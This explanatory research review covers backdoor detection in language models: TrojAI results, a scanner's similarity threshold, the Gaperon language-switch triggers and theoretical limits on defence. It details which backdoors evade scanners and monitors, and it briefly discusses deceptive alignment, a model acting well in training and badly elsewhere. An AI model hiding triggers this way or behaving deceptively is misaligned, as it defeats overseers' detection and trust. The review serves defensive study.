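TrojAI's testers checked whether unreliable backdoors are harder to detect by running existing detectors on models they had left out of the official rounds because the triggers worked too rarely. Reese and colleagues report little difference for models that answer questions from a text. The median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though most of these backdoors scored only 0.1 to 0.4 for producing the attacker's answer. The official round had required 0.75.

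The results were different for large language models. The testers used 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. Four detectors that had perfect scores in the official round had widely varying scores on these models, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few to show how detection depends on the attack success rate.

Microsoft's scanner could lose a weak backdoor in its fourth step, even after finding the exact trigger. Suppose the trigger produces the fixed sentence for $k$ of the 24 test questions, and the other answers have nothing in common. The similarity score is then about

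$$
\frac{k(k-1)}{24 \times 23}.
$$

This passes the threshold of 0.5 only if $k$ is at least 18. A trigger that worked on half the questions would score 0.24, and the scanner would classify the model as clean. The test for insecure code flags a model only if the rate of vulnerable programs more than doubles, so it would miss a rise like the one CrowdStrike measured in DeepSeek-R1, from 19% to 27%.

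A delay between the trigger and the target behaviour also makes detection harder. TrojAI's testers trained linear probes to recognise an active backdoor, and how well the probes worked depended mainly on where the poisoned examples had placed the target text. The best probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the text came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. A search that scores only the first few tokens of an answer would probably have similar trouble.

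A TrojAI team from Indiana University analysed what makes a backdoor detectable in general. They compared the inputs and outputs of the model's legitimate task with those of the task that includes the backdoor. If $d$ is the distance between these two distributions, then

$$
\left(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\,\Pr(B)
$$

provided that $\kappa\beta \ge 1$. Here $\Pr(B)$ is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work, and $\beta$ measures how much weight the backdoor task gives to inputs with the trigger. $\kappa$ measures how much rarer inputs become when someone adds the trigger, and $\Delta$ how much the trigger changes the outputs. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

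Suppose a trigger works on every input, already appears in 5% of ordinary data, and is no more common in the backdoor task. Then $\Pr(B)=1$, $\kappa=20$, $\beta=0.05$ and $Z=1$, so $d$ lies between $0.05\Delta$ and 0.05. If the trigger changes the output completely, $\Delta=1$ and $d$ is 0.05. If $\Delta$ is only 0.1, $d$ could be as low as 0.005. The hardest backdoors to detect therefore have a common trigger, work on few inputs and change the output only slightly. A backdoor is easier to detect if near matches to its trigger also activate it, because they increase $\Pr(B)$. The formula does not predict how often a particular scanner will fail.

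### Poisoned examples that the model does not repeat

If a model does not reproduce its poisoned examples, Microsoft's second step cannot find the trigger, and the third can only rank ordinary phrases. Haselhorst and colleagues' model reproduced almost none of them. The third step could still identify the trigger if another method supplied it.

This problem may grow with the size of the training set. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the set grows. If 500 are enough, they would make up half of a set of 1,000 examples but only 0.05% of a set of a million. A model trained on the larger set would probably leak none of them in the scanner's 510 attempts, unless it had memorised them unusually well. If an attacker edits neurons directly instead, the model has no poisoned examples to memorise.

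The first step also relies on the trigger being at the start of a user's message. A trigger planted during a model's original training, before the model learned any chat format, might not appear there.

### A trigger that switches English to French

Two 2026 studies, by overlapping teams in Paris, examined a trigger of this kind in Gaperon, a family of language models. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless triggers during the original training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

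Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the triggers use the same parts of the model as ordinary French and German. They studied attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. First they gave the model English text with a fake Latin trigger. They then replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured

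$$
\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, head } h \text{ replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})
$$

where $y$ is the first token of a French continuation. A large value means that head $h$ helps to cause the switch. They repeated the test without triggers, using text in French and in English, to find the heads that normally set the output language.

In the model with 8 billion parameters, the ten most important attention heads for the French trigger included five of the ten most important for ordinary French. For German, the two lists shared six. Across three model sizes, the lists shared three to six heads, while chance would give almost none. A search for unfamiliar internal activity could therefore miss the trigger, because much of the activity also occurs when the model writes ordinary French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads responsible for known behaviours,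 but warn that disabling them could damage the model's ordinary abilities.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position in the text, and the final layer turns this signal into French output. To study the layers in between, the researchers trained linear probes at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences.

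The probes classified ordinary French as French at every layer, but they classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the end. Disrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still there. An investigator who correctly guessed that the target was French, and looked for French in those middle and late layers, would have missed the signal.

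The two studies are partly compatible, although their advice seems to conflict: one recommends monitoring the model's language components, and the other finds that language probes fail. The clearest shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output, where triggered and ordinary French converge. But Kulumba and colleagues found no clear contribution from any single component between layers 8 and 30, apart from an unstable one at layer 17. Their tests replaced the trigger with random noise instead of a fake trigger and used a different measure of French, which may explain the disagreement.

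Both studies cover only harmless language-switching backdoors, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuits in the same way. Kulumba and colleagues also found that the normal direction for French is poorly defined in many of the layers where the probes failed, so they could not confirm geometrically that the trigger's signal is separate from that direction.

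A search for inputs might do better than these internal checks, because the trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders. Microsoft's third step would probably also detect the switch to French, because the switch makes the model's usual English answer very unlikely. The fourth step could still miss the backdoor, because French answers to 24 different questions are no more alike than English ones.

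### When defence is possible in theory

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses backdoor defence as a game in which the defender has to decide whether a particular input is the trigger when the model receives it, rather than search the model for its trigger.

The attacker first chooses how likely each input is, and an original function $f$ that answers every input with 0 or 1. Chance then picks one input $x^*$ as the trigger. The attacker next chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on the trigger but almost always agrees with $f$:

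$$
f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*), \qquad \Pr\big[f^*(x)\ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon
$$

Finally, the defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which. The defender can examine the entire function.

The theorems that favour the defender require a randomly chosen trigger. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original. The defender could then only guess. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the theorems do not apply directly to them.

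Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of

$$
\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(D\varepsilon)\Big)
$$

where $\Theta$ means up to a constant factor. $D$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way. The defender trains a new function on a small sample of the suspect's answers, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote on the input in question. If $\varepsilon$ is small, most samples contain no input on which the original and backdoored functions differ. The new functions therefore tend to answer as the original would have. If they disagree with the suspect, the defender flags the input.

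The proof gives the defender a winning probability of about $1-15D\varepsilon$. With $D=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, the defender wins 99.85% of the time, but with $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ the formula gives no guarantee. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own team's work, says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a 99% guarantee would require the two functions to differ on no more than about one input in ten trillion. The summary adds that learning often works better in practice than such bounds suggest.

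If computing time is limited, the voting defence still works for any class of functions that the defender can learn efficiently. Some classes, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree answers by following a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint. Christiano and colleagues show that, for random inputs, the defender only has to count the questions an input passes through. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an endpoint 30 questions deep, so an input that does is suspicious.

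Christiano and colleagues are interested in checking how a model reached its answer partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. In that case nobody picks the trigger at random, and training new copies might reproduce the same fault, but such a check could still work.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found efficiently, either by scanning the model or by checking each input.

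### Whether the assumptions still hold

The proof for checks on each input assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that if two programs behave the same, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart.

In October 2026, proofs found by AI refuted a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. It held that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). A simpler refutation followed a month later (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

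The backdoor theorem requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm can break the two assumptions, so it does not depend on that hypothesis. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be much slower than polynomial. For a problem of size $n=10{,}000$, $2^{\sqrt n}$ is about $10^{30}$ steps, while $n^3$ is $10^{12}$.

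Researchers are now applying the new results to cryptography. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive a faster attack on some versions of a problem that many encryption schemes rely on. The attack depends on theorems in recent preprints. It takes effect only on astronomically large problems, so Smart does not present it as practical. None of these results breaks the assumptions behind the backdoor theorem, but those assumptions remain unproved.

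The impossibility results concern the worst case, in which an attacker can build any model and knows the defender's method. Most attackers in the published research instead add poisoned examples and train the model in the usual way. This often leaves traces, such as the memorised triggers and unusual attention that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. But many of those attackers did not try to remove the traces, so the success of current scanners is weaker evidence that they would work against attackers who do.

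Information about a model's training could also help the defender. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone with the secret information used to make their undetectable backdoor could easily detect it. An attacker would not share this information, but a company that trains its own model can record the whole training process. ARC suggests studying whether such records would make detection feasible when the finished model alone is not enough.
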